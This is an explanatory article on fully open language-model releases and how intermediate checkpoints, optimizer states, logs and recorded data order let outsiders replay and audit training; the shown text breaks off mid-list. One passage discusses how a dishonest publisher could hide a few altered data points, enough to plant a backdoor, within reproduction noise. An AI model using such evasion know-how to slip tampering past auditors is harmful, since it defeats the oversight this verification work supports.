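# Fully open model releases: intermediate checkpoints, training logs and data order, and what they let outsiders verify

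## What a fully open release contains

A fully open release of a language model includes the final weights, the training data, the code, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and the training logs. Most downloadable models come with far less, typically the final weights and a technical report. The nonprofit EleutherAI with its Pythia models, the LLM360 project, and the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo have released much more. Researchers use these releases to study how a model acquires its abilities, and outsiders can use them to examine whether a model was trained the way its publisher describes.

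### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A language model computes the probability that each possible token (a word or a fragment of one) comes next in a piece of text. The adjustable numbers in this computation are the model's weights, and even a small modern model has about a billion of them. They start out random, and training changes them gradually until the model's predictions fit a large body of text.

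Training proceeds in steps, each using one batch of text. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides a step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts the tokens of the batch, and the program computes the loss, a measure of the error. In the backward pass, the program computes each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. Batches in recent training runs typically hold 4 million to 60 million tokens. Meta's first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took about 350,000 steps.

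The usual optimizer for language models is Adam or a close variant. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. With their default settings, a new gradient g changes a weight w in this way:

- m becomes 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g
- v becomes 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²
- w becomes w − 0.001 × m / √v

The full rule also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero and a correction for both averages starting at zero. The correction fades as training goes on.

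Suppose a weight is 0.5 after ten thousand steps, with m = 0.02 and v = 0.0004, and the next batch yields a gradient of −0.01. The new m is 0.018 − 0.001 = 0.017. The new v is 0.0003997, and its square root is about 0.02. The weight therefore falls by 0.001 × 0.017 / 0.02 = 0.00085, to 0.49915. The negative gradient alone would have raised the weight, but the average over earlier batches was positive and larger.

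A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Teams save them mainly so that they can recover from a crash. The optimizer state consists of the two averages, m and v, for every weight. Without it, someone resuming from a checkpoint must start both averages at zero. In the example, the correction for that start then moves the weight by the full step size against the sign of the gradient. The weight rises to 0.501 on the same batch that lowered it in the original run. The averages build up again over tens of steps for m and thousands for v, but by then the resumed run has diverged from the original. For this reason, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, counts the optimizer state as part of a checkpoint.

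Optimizer state takes a lot of storage, however. By Hugging Face's figures, Adam's averages take 8 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes for the weight itself in the format that most training computations use. For a model with 7 billion weights, that adds 56 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte file at every checkpoint. A checkpoint with its optimizer state and a record of the run's position in the data is a full state, from which training can continue as if it had never stopped. One recent suite, *SwaFlow* (2026), includes 386 full states.

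### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much an outsider can find out depends first on what the publisher releases. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a full account of its architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. Users can alter the finished model and measure it as thoroughly as they like, but they have only the publisher's description of the data and the training.

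Most models that people call "open source", including Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more accurately called "open-weight", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because their developers withhold the training code and data. The report reserves "fully open" for models whose weights, data and code are all free to download and use. The Open Source Initiative's official definition, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, is less strict. It requires code and information about the data, but it does not treat the training data as equivalent to source code. A late draft mentioned intermediate checkpoints and the final optimizer state only as examples of what a developer might include. The label "open source" therefore leaves it unclear whether an outsider could retrace any part of the training.

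A minority of releases give substantial access to code and data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text), classified 27 entries as open weights and 14 as open source or reproducible.

### Seven items, and what each is good for

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) made a finer comparison in *LLM360*, the paper that introduced the models Amber and CrystalCoder. They checked sixteen releases, from GPT-J in May 2021 to their own two in December 2023, against seven items.

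| Item | Releases with it, of 16 | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 10 | Read and run the procedure that turned data into weights |
| Settings, such as learning rate and batch size | 14 | Run that code as the publisher ran it |
| Model checkpoints | 9 | Measure the model at points along the run |
| Optimizer states | 6 | Resume training from a checkpoint without a jolt |
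| Data mixture | 12 | See which sources went in, and in what proportions |
| Data order | 6 | Find the text that the model met between two checkpoints |
| Available data | 8 | Search the text itself, for instance for benchmark questions |

The items are much more useful together than separately. Meta disclosed the data mixture of its first LLaMA model but neither the processing code nor the training code. Other groups rebuilt the mixture, but the models they trained on it did not fully match LLaMA's benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues infer that an undisclosed processing or training step made the difference. They also found it essential to keep one table in the model's position encoding at 32-bit precision, a small setting that a summary of a training run could easily omit.

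The two rarest items, optimizer states and a reproducible data order, are the important ones for checking a publisher's account. The same six releases include both, and they are the only releases with all seven items. Without the data order, an outsider knows what the full training text contained but not which part of it turned one checkpoint into the next. Without the optimizer state, an outsider who trains on the right text still updates the weights in the wrong direction at first, as in the example above. Liu and colleagues also found that newer and more capable models tended to come with fewer of the items. Mistral and Yi, both from late 2023, had none.

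The LLM360 team assigned these marks itself, including those for its own models. An independent source, the European Open Source AI Index, records open data, training code and 360 checkpoints in the April 2026 version of its *Amber* entry. But it has no field for optimizer states or data order, the two points on which an auditor would most want a second opinion.

LLM360 also publishes training logs, which are not among the seven. They record the loss, the overall size of the gradients, the load on the processors and the results of tests during the run. A log is easy to share, and outsiders can compare its numbers with measurements on the checkpoints.

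### Why the same recipe gives slightly different weights

Rerunning the training with all seven items generally does not reproduce the published weights exactly, because of how computers round numbers. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the company Thinking Machines, gives a three-number example in which the order of operations changes the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the format holds only about sixteen digits and the 0.1 is lost in the first sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

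A training step involves an enormous number of sums, and the processors (GPUs) split each long sum among many units working at once. When each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the terms are added in whatever order the units happen to finish. This is less common than many people think. Thinking Machines points out that the forward pass of a language model normally gives identical results each time on the same machine with the same inputs. The main exception in training is the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how hundreds of processing units there add to the same gradient in an uncontrolled order. Software can impose a fixed order, but in a widely used implementation this cuts the speed of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9 percent.

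A fixed order on one machine does not help an outsider who has a different one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used the same software version, random seed and available deterministic settings on three types of GPU, and the runs still diverged. The chips have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so software divides the sums differently on each, and differences in memory and caches also change the timing. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse: a deterministic computation gives the same result each time on the same machine in the same environment, while a bitwise reproducible one also gives the same bits on different hardware, which requires specially written operations.

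Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a very small network in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. They trained the network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects, with identical inputs each time and only one operation whose order could vary. The runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar loss. When they removed all variation from the prediction stage, the networks' outputs still differed by an average of about four parts in a million. But each run took less than a second. A language model trains for hundreds of thousands of steps, and each step starts from the rounding differences left by earlier ones, so this experiment is weak evidence of how far two long runs would drift apart.

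### The training transcript as a claim

A file of final weights does not show how they were produced. The publisher may have trained the model on undocumented texts or changed some weights by hand after training, and tests of the finished model may never include an input that reveals this. Shavit proposed that developers keep a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the training data in order and a series of intermediate weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops tests for such transcripts. A fully open release with all seven items is in effect a public training transcript.

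A transcript breaks one large claim about a model into many small ones. For each segment of training between neighbouring checkpoints, the publisher claims that the stated data and settings led from the first checkpoint to the second. An auditor, meaning any outsider who wants to check, can replay a segment by loading its first checkpoint, training on the stated data and comparing the result with the second checkpoint.

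Shavit lists four reasons why an auditor cannot simply rerun all of training and compare the results. Developers want to keep their data and weights secret, the rerun would cost as much as the original, hardware noise would make the two runs diverge, and a dishonest developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights. A fully open release removes only the first reason.

Replaying training is expensive, so an auditor can replay only some of the segments and has to rely on cheaper tests for the rest. Choi and colleagues remark that a government that reran everything would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Even an honest replay will miss the published checkpoint by some distance, called the reproduction error, because of noise. The auditor must therefore set a tolerance, the largest distance to accept as ordinary. Honest publishers will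 fail if the tolerance is too tight, but a small undeclared change to the weights or the data can pass as noise if it is too loose.

A publisher can make a crude false transcript with no effort by declaring that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. Choi and colleagues therefore require that the declared data could really have produced the checkpoints, and that the rules for an acceptable run be strict enough to prevent the publisher from finding a second dataset that really does lead to the same weights. Replay can help check only the first requirement. The second calls for constraints that the publisher accepts before training begins, such as a random starting point that others can verify.

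Even where these tests work, Choi and colleagues expect any practical check to miss a transcript that is false in only a few data points. Donaghy and colleagues argue that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A transcript's value as evidence therefore depends on how large an edit could go undetected in the noise between two published checkpoints, and on how far that size can be reduced by more closely spaced checkpoints, a complete record of the data order and more exact arithmetic.

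Few publishers had this question in mind. Liu and colleagues describe Pythia's checkpoints as support for research on scaling and on how models learn. Their own paper names data provenance among its aims, but their concern is that users cannot inspect the sources for bias or leaked test questions. They do not consider a publisher who misreports the sources. A researcher who wants to plot when an ability appears needs only well-spaced checkpoints and loses little if some are missing. The training program behind *SwaFlow* saved a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, and its makers released mostly every second one. That is ample for a learning curve, but an auditor who wanted to test one of the longer segments would have to train on 40 billion tokens. Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in 2026, is among the few models built for auditors from the start. It comes with a checkpoint every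 100 steps and a program for rerunning any single step on ordinary hardware.

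## What the main releases publish, and at what spacing

To replay the training between two consecutive checkpoints, an auditor must train on anywhere from about 2 billion tokens, for most of a Pythia run, to 500 billion, where SwaFlow's checkpoints are sparsest. Some releases include optimizer states and others don't, and their documentation is sometimes wrong about this.

### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced sixteen models from EleutherAI, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of it without near-duplicate documents. Every run had 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), for a total of just under 300 billion tokens.

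EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model. One holds the random starting weights (step 0), ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come from every thousandth step. Other developers offered far fewer at the time. Biderman and colleagues counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family. EleutherAI also published the shuffled, tokenized text and a script that shows which sequences went into each batch.

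The ten early checkpoints cover less than half a percent of the run, but they are unusually convenient for an auditor. A replay from step 0 needs no published optimizer state, because Adam's two averages start at zero, but a replay from any later checkpoint does. Starting from step 0, the auditor reaches the first checkpoint after one step and all ten within 512 steps, or about 1.1 billion tokens. The auditor can measure how far the replay is from the published model at each checkpoint and see how quickly the reproduction error grows.

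Whether outsiders can download the optimizer states depends on the model. As of March 2025, EleutherAI's *pythia* (2021), the project's code repository, offered them only for the final step. EleutherAI asked researchers to email for the others, saying that the files were large and it expected little demand. For the model with 1 billion weights, however, EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* provides the original training files for all 154 checkpoints, including optimizer states. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* does the same for one of the PolyPythias, a set of 45 extra runs with different random seeds and up to 410 million weights. EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-12b-v1* is a similar repository for the largest model, but a user's question there, headed "Missing files?", stayed open for more than a year. The 1-billion-weight model is therefore the safest choice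 for someone who wants to replay a late segment of training.

That model also differs from the rest in its number format. EleutherAI trained all the models in mixed precision, with most of the computation using 16-bit numbers. It usually used the FP16 format, but the 1-billion-weight model's loss rose suddenly late in training and the team could not fix the problem in FP16, so they trained that model in BF16. BF16 can represent much larger and smaller numbers than FP16, but with fewer significant digits. An auditor who used the wrong format would introduce rounding differences that are not evidence of dishonesty by the publisher.

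The ordinary download files also round the weights. A checkpoint of EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b* comes as two files totaling 13.85 gigabytes, or two bytes (16 bits) per weight. Mixed-precision training normally updates a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights, so a 16-bit file only approximates the weights at that point in training.

Pythia's records are easy for an auditor to misread. EleutherAI found inconsistencies between its original runs, retrained the entire suite, and kept the old models under the label "v0". Three of the v0 sizes used batches twice as large as the others and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. EleutherAI later renamed these checkpoints to match the other models, so the one labelled step 1000 comes from step 500. Anyone reproducing the run who took the label literally would make twice as many updates as the original run did. The loss logs are public, but EleutherAI calls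 them "messy" and gives only a "rough and partial" list of which log belongs to which model, covering seven of the sixteen models.

Some of the promised checkpoints were also missing for a time. In a discussion thread, *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, a user listed steps of the 12-billion-weight model that could not be downloaded. They included steps 49,000, 50,000 and 51,000, which left a gap of 4,000 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens, between available checkpoints. EleutherAI later uploaded the missing files. The gap was evidently an accident, but an outsider could not have distinguished it from one left deliberately to hide something.

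Even researchers who only want to study learning sometimes need closer spacing. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* comes from a 2026 study of how a model learns to pick the right name to complete a sentence. For part of training, the model does worse at this than chance. The published checkpoints were too far apart to show when, so the researchers trained a new copy for 10,000 steps and saved it every 50 steps through the period of interest. Performance was lowest at step 2,850. But the new copy had a different random seed, so its checkpoints show what a similar model does between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and are not evidence of what EleutherAI's model did there.

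Biderman and colleagues reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark by retraining some of their models with most of the pronouns in the last 7 or 21 percent of the training text changed to feminine ones. The shorter stretch covers about 21 billion tokens, and a Pythia release has ten checkpoints within it. Because the change runs through the whole stretch, an auditor could test for it by replaying any one segment between those checkpoints on the original text.

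### Amber and its defects

Amber, the first model from LLM360, has 6.7 billion weights and the same architecture as Meta's first LLaMA. Its makers shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens of text, divided them into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint for each chunk. Each chunk contains about 3.5 billion tokens, so the checkpoints are roughly 760 training steps apart. At the training speed Liu and colleagues report, one chunk took about 100 minutes on 224 GPUs.

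Matching a checkpoint to its training text is easier for Amber than for most models. In the discussion thread *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a team member confirmed that the checkpoints are evenly spaced and that each file in the public dataset corresponds to one of them. But if every checkpoint was saved after a file, the 360 checkpoints don't include the random starting weights, so outsiders can't replay the first segment of training from its beginning, which they can do with Pythia.

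Liu and colleagues also disclose three defects in the run. The most serious is that their software never saved the optimizer states, so Adam's averages restarted from zero whenever training resumed from a checkpoint. The team suspects that this contributed to the numerical failures described below.

Each reset probably did only brief damage. Amber's optimizer multiplies the old value of v by 0.95 at every step, compared with 0.999 in Adam's default settings. After 100 steps, less than 1 percent of the old average is left, so a resumed run had rebuilt both averages well before the end of the chunk. By then, though, the reset had changed the path of the weights, and an auditor who starts the averages from zero where the original run did not will also get different weights.

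The second defect is that the early checkpoints were saved in BF16, although training kept the weights as 32-bit numbers. The team later noticed and corrected the mistake. In the previous section's worked example, one training step lowered a weight from 0.5 to 0.49915. Near that value, BF16 can represent 0.5 and about 0.49805 but nothing in between, so 0.49915 is rounded to 0.5 and the saved checkpoint doesn't show the step. Liu and colleagues think these rounded checkpoints may have made the model somewhat less accurate. The rounding also limits what an auditor can detect, because a weight change smaller than the gap between BF16 values may not appear in the file.

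Both defects matter less where training restarted, because the original run also loaded the saved file, with whatever rounding it contained, and began with both averages at zero. An auditor can do the same without the optimizer state. The difficulty is finding out which chunks began with a restart. The public logs may help, since a reset can show up as a jump in the loss.

The third defect is that the team skipped four entire chunks in training because the loss became NaN ("not a number", a sign that the computation had failed) on each of them. They planned to use the four later, but the same failure occurred wherever they put them. To reach the planned number of steps, they repeated the first four chunks. Amber therefore never learned from about 14 billion tokens of its declared data and saw another 14 billion twice. An auditor who trained the model on the original 360 chunks in order would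 depart from the actual training run at the first skipped chunk.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless list optimizer states as released in both their comparison table and their conclusion. The account of the defect is much more likely to be right, because it is specific and unflattering to the team. If it is, Amber has six of the table's seven items rather than all seven, and at most five of the sixteen releases include optimizer states. The table also marks Pythia's optimizer states as released, but more than a year later EleutherAI still offered most of them only on request. Tables like this are useful for finding candidates, but an auditor should download the files before relying on a table's marks.

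### CrystalCoder and K2

CrystalCoder also has 6.7 billion weights. Its makers trained it on about 1.38 trillion tokens of English and computer code and published 143 checkpoints. The checkpoints are 9.7 billion tokens apart on average, nearly three times Amber's spacing.

LLM360 trained CrystalCoder in three stages, first on 345 billion tokens of general text, then on 927 billion tokens of text and code, and finally on 110 billion tokens of mostly Python and web code. An auditor needs to know which stage a segment of training belongs to, because the data mixture changes between stages. LLM360 used a supercomputer built from Cerebras processors, which are very different from GPUs. Most auditors would have to replay the training on a different kind of machine, and could expect a larger reproduction error for that reason alone.

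Liu and colleagues say they fixed most of Amber's problems in their later training runs. They mark optimizer states as released for CrystalCoder too, and they promised to release a much larger model in full. LLM360's later models include K2-65B and K2-V2, which has 70 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) counts K2-V2 among the fully open models.

### OLMo, Apertus and Marin

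The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its first OLMo in early 2024, and EleutherAI lists it among the projects that Pythia inspired. The official checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter model in the next generation, OLMo 2, are much further apart than Pythia's. Early in training, they come from steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, after 21, 42 and 63 billion tokens.

Ai2 later wanted to offer a closer view of this period, but the weights between those checkpoints were no longer publicly available. For *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, it loaded the official starting weights and trained again. It warns that the results may differ slightly from the original because training is not deterministic. The new checkpoints therefore do not fill the gaps in the old run. They may still be useful to auditors, since both runs have checkpoints at 21, 42 and 63 billion tokens. If the second run used the same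 data in the same order, the distance between each pair of checkpoints directly measures reproduction error on Ai2's own equipment.

Olmo 3, released in late 2025, comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages followed before fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues say they release all intermediate checkpoints, as well as the training code and logs for both the base and fine-tuned models. The launch post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, promised further additions by the end of that year.

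Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's data as pools and mixes. The pools are the cleaned source texts, with 9 trillion tokens for pretraining. The mixes are the tokens that Ai2 used for training, and they can repeat some documents from the pools and leave out others. Ai2 also publishes a 150-billion-token sample for experiments that use little compute. Only a full mix can serve as the declared data when an auditor replays the training.

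Spacing matters more as models grow. Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens in 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes. This is an average of about 135 million tokens per GPU per day. At that rate, a segment of 20 billion tokens would take a single GPU about five months.

Ettinger and colleagues describe two more model families as fully open: Marin, from Stanford University, and the Swiss model Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights. They call these families fully open because both provide material from throughout development, not only the final weights. They do not specify how far apart the checkpoints should be or whether optimizer states should be included, so two releases can both qualify even if replaying a segment of one takes ten times as much compute as replaying a segment of the other.

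### SwaFlow

Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and two other Japanese institutes published SwaFlow in November 2026. Unusually, every checkpoint it releases is a full state. Four of its seven main runs trained flow models, which learn to recover text from random noise and have between 175 million and 3.7 billion weights. The other three trained ordinary models that predict the next token. All seven runs used the same data in the same order.

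The spacing of the 386 released states varies. Each ordinary model has 50, one for every 40 billion tokens up to 2 trillion. The three smaller flow models have 58 each, because the researchers also released states 20 billion tokens apart between 1.9 and 2 trillion, where they compared two ways of finishing training. The largest flow model has 62. Its training continued to 4 trillion tokens, but the release includes only four states after 2 trillion, 500 billion tokens apart. One of those intervals contains nearly 60,000 steps.

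The seven main runs saved 700 states up to 2 trillion tokens, and 362 of them are public. *SwaFlow* lists what is missing and what this prevents. For example, outsiders cannot recreate one experimental branch of the 1-billion-weight model, because it began from the state at 0.9 trillion tokens, which is not public. They also cannot recompute the final model from the released states alone, because it is a weighted average of saved states taken from the complete series.

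The released states for the flow models also omit the state of the random-number generator, which training uses to add noise to the text at each step. A replay of any segment therefore has the right optimizer state and text but different noise, so it cannot be expected to reach the published weights, even on the same machine. The three ordinary models train on clean text, which makes them better subjects for a replay.

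Four of the releases document their checkpoints over a whole run:

| | Pythia | Amber | CrystalCoder | SwaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 million to 12 billion | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 161 million to 3.7 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.26 trillion | 1.38 trillion | 2 trillion (4 trillion for the largest) |
| Checkpoints per model | 154 | 360 | 143 | 50 to 62 |
| Usual spacing in tokens | 2.1 billion | 3.5 billion | 9.7 billion (average) | 40 billion |
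| Optimizer states | All steps for the 1-billion-weight model, often only the final step for others | Never saved | Marked as released | In every released state |
| Training logs | Public, partly matched to models | Public | Public | Not in the list of released items |
| Data order | Public | Public, but four chunks skipped | Marked as released | Public |

### What it costs to store a run

Storage is the main reason for publishing fewer checkpoints, or publishing them without optimizer states. For a model with 7 billion weights and as many checkpoints as Amber, the totals are:

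| Contents of each checkpoint | One checkpoint | 360 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 14 GB | 5 TB |
| 32-bit weights | 28 GB | 10 TB |
| 32-bit weights and Adam's averages | 84 GB | 30 TB |

Real files are sometimes larger still. The documentation for EleutherAI's training software, in a copy kept by ecosyste.ms, lists two versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. The weights alone take 39 gigabytes, and the version with optimizer states takes 268, almost seven times as much. This ratio would be expected if the larger version contains 16-bit weights, a 32-bit copy of them and the two averages, which together take 14 bytes per weight.

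Storing all 154 checkpoints of all sixteen Pythia models with optimizer states, at 14 bytes per weight, would take about 107 terabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for the 16-bit weights alone. That difference makes it easy to understand why EleutherAI sends most optimizer states only on request. The unreleased states from SwaFlow's seven main runs would add only about 9 terabytes, at 12 bytes per weight for 32-bit weights and both optimizer averages.

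Storage needs grow quickly as checkpoints get closer together. Over Amber's run of about 274,000 steps, saving a full state every 100 steps would have taken about 230 terabytes, and saving one at every step would have taken about 23,000. A model the size of K2-V2 or the larger Apertus needs ten times as much storage per checkpoint as Amber. Open-1B does provide a checkpoint every 100 steps, but it is a much smaller model.

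A publisher could save most of this space without making any segment impossible to replay. If Amber's makers had released a full state at every tenth checkpoint and only 16-bit weights at the others, the total would have been under 8 terabytes instead of 30. To test a segment with no full state at its start, an auditor would train forward from the last full state before it, comparing the weights at each checkpoint along the way. In the worst case, checking one chunk would require training on ten, or 35 billion tokens, and rounding differences would build up over all ten.

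## How the order of the training data is recorded and rebuilt

To replay a segment of training, an auditor needs the exact batches that the original run used. Publishers seldom store these batches. Most release the materials and instructions for rebuilding them, and a small mistake in following the instructions can put the wrong text in every later batch. The replay then fails to reproduce the published checkpoint, even though the publisher was honest.

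### From documents to batches

The first step is to fix the set of documents, and naming a public corpus may not be enough to do that. Ai2's Dolma 3 Mix, for example, marks duplicated passages in its web text for removal but does not specify how to remove them. *SwaFlow* left them in, so its training text differs from that of Ai2's own models. The passages make up 1.63 percent of the text but occur in 14.3 percent of the documents. An outsider therefore needs either the fully filtered documents or the exact version of the corpus and the filtering code.

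The tokenizer turns each document into a list of integers. A different version of the tokenizer can produce a list of a different length, so the publisher must release either the tokenizer or the tokenized text. EleutherAI's instructions for Pythia, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, recommend using the tokenized text rather than tokenizing the Pile again. They also give a checksum for the tokenized file, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes.

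Next, a program joins the documents end to end, usually with a separator token after each one, and cuts the result into windows of equal length. Suppose the documents are A B C, D E and F G H I, the separator is a slash, and each window holds four tokens. The windows are then "A B C /", "D E / F" and "G H I /". Without separators, the first two windows are "A B C D" and "E F G H". A wrong assumption about the separator shifts every later window, so the publisher must state the separator and the window length.

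Pythia's windows have 2,049 tokens, although the model reads 2,048 at a time. In *Batch Viewer* (prakharg24, 2023), Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI explained that the model reads the first 2,048 tokens and has to predict the last 2,048, which are the same text shifted by one token.

Some programs avoid splitting documents where possible. *Data loading*, a page in the documentation for Ai2's training library OLMo-core, describes an option that packs whole documents into windows as tightly as possible. By default, this option packs each source file separately, so an outsider rebuilding the data order also needs to know how the publisher divided the text into files.

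The program also shuffles the documents before joining them, the windows after cutting them, or both. A random-number generator sets the order, starting from a seed, which is a number chosen in advance. The publisher can release either the shuffled order itself or the seed and the code that produced it.

Finally, the program groups the windows into batches in order. If every batch has B windows and both windows and batches are numbered from zero, batch n contains windows n × B to (n + 1) × B − 1. For Pythia, B is 1,024, so batch 50,000 starts at window 51,200,000. Open-1B's batches grew from 768 windows to 1,152 and then to 2,304, so an auditor needs the schedule of batch sizes to work out which windows a batch contains. Processors split the windows in each batch between them. How they split them affects only the rounding, as long as the shares add up to the right batch.

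### What each release provides

EleutherAI trained Pythia with software that records the order of the training data in three lists, called index maps. NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale* describes them. The document index lists the documents in shuffled order, the sample index records where each window of text starts in that list, and the shuffle index gives the order in which training uses the windows. To find the text at a given position in the training order, a program looks up the window's number in the shuffle index, its starting point in the sample index, and the document in the document index.

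A user requested these maps in March 2024, according to EleutherAI's *Issues* page. EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* now provides them for ten seeds, at about 2.8 gigabytes per seed. The tokenized text takes roughly 600 gigabytes, so storing a complete order adds less than half a percent to that.

EleutherAI also offers the text already cut into windows and in training order, so an outsider doesn't need the maps. Row k × 1,024 + j is item j of batch k. But users have found that the files do not match the documentation. EleutherAI's instructions describe a separator between documents, but in *Sequence "packing" logic*, the user pietrolesci noticed that a sample of the windows had none. In *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled*, markschoene then reported that the smallest token number recorded during a training loop was 2, whereas the separator is token 0. In the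 *Batch Viewer* thread, pietrolesci later concluded that the Pythia runs had used no separators, but nobody from EleutherAI confirmed this there. Another user in the thread measured windows of 2,050 tokens, and no one explained why.

The published weights could help show whether the training text contained a particular separator token. If a token never appears in that text, its row in the model's input embedding table receives no gradient and changes only through weight decay. An auditor could compare that row across checkpoints before attempting a replay.

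Amber's order needs much less reconstruction, because each checkpoint has its own data file. The files in LLM360's *Amber-Data* contain text already tokenized and cut into windows, and they come with a short program for reading them. The auditor still has to divide each file into batches and account for the skipped chunks. The format is convenient enough that an outsider, pietrolesci, copied the idea for Pythia, repackaging the tokenized Pile as a table that gives each window's batch number.

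Ai2 publishes OLMo's tokenized text in many separate files and lists the files in each mix. *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a guide to reading this data with MaxText instead of Ai2's own software, shows how to use such a list to download the 6-trillion-token pretraining mix from Ai2's public storage. MaxText treats the files as one long stream and cuts it into non-overlapping windows.

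OLMo-core then uses a seed to build an index of all the windows. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader* offers three ways to shuffle: across all sources together, within each source in turn, or within each source before interleaving them. The same seed gives a different order under each. The code can also filter out windows in which a short pattern repeats too often, with a default limit of 32 repetitions. An auditor who left this filter off would train on text that the original run ignored. To rebuild the order, an outsider needs either the finished index or the file list together with the seed and all these settings.

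SwaFlow sets its training order with a keyed permutation, a formula that converts any position in the order directly into a window number, instead of storing a shuffled list. The release includes the seed and the formula's settings, a list of the input files with checksums, and an index of where each document starts and ends. A command-line tool uses these to list the documents used in any training step.

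The makers also supply three checks. One compares the tokens delivered to training at a chosen step with the source documents, another rebuilds the plan and the held-out text byte for byte, and the third checks that no held-out text entered training. All three passed on a trial build of 1 billion tokens, one two-thousandth of the length of the main runs. To check the actual training order, the makers traced 170 sequences from eight points in training back to their documents, and every token matched. If the sequences were a random sample, it would be unlikely that more than about 2 percent of the order is wrong. This result is good evidence that the tool works, but it can't rule out a few substituted documents.

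| Release | Published form of the order | How an outsider finds batch n |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Windows in training order, or tokenized documents with index maps | Read 1,024 rows, starting at row 1,024 × n |
| Amber | One file of windows per checkpoint | Open the segment's file and count off batches, allowing for skipped chunks |
| OLMo | List of token files, seed and settings | Rebuild the index with OLMo-core |
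| SwaFlow | Seed, formula, file list and document index | Run the released tool for step n |

### Why a seed alone can fail

In some training programs, the data order depends on the number of processors. *MTP-120M / flame /data.py*, the data loader published with a small model, gives each processor its own portion of the documents and a separate random number generator. The generator's seed is the processor's number plus the number of completed passes through the data.

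Suppose two processors share eight documents in this way, with documents 1 to 4 on the first and 5 to 8 on the second. If each processor contributes one document to the first batch, that batch always has one from each half. An auditor with a single GPU would shuffle all eight together and could draw documents 2 and 3, both from the first half. The auditor would then train on a different batch from the original run, even though both used the published seed correctly.

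The order can also change with the hardware or software. Donaghy and colleagues point out that random-number generators on processors and GPUs from different makers produce different numbers from the same seed. Python's built-in method for converting a name into a number gives a different result each time the program starts, so an auditor can't use a seed derived from it to rebuild the order. For similar reasons, EleutherAI tells users who want to retrain Pythia to install version 1.0 of its training software. According to OLMo-core's *data.data_loader*, anyone who uses the loader outside Ai2's training program must call one function before each pass through the data and another after it, or the order will be incorrect.

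Saving the finished order avoids most of these problems. The BigScience project, which made BLOOM, did this for an earlier 13-billion-parameter model. *This data is from 13B-en training* contains the shuffled indices that the program generated when training started. Another solution is to make the order independent of the number of machines used. MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataset* saves a "canonical" number of machines along with the seed, so that training can resume on a different number of machines without changing the shuffle.

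### Open-1B's single stream

Donaghy and colleagues went further with Open-1B and defined one sequence of windows before considering the machines at all. The sequence depends only on the seed and the lists of files. Three kinds of random choice produce it:

- One generator, started from the seed alone, repeatedly picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code.
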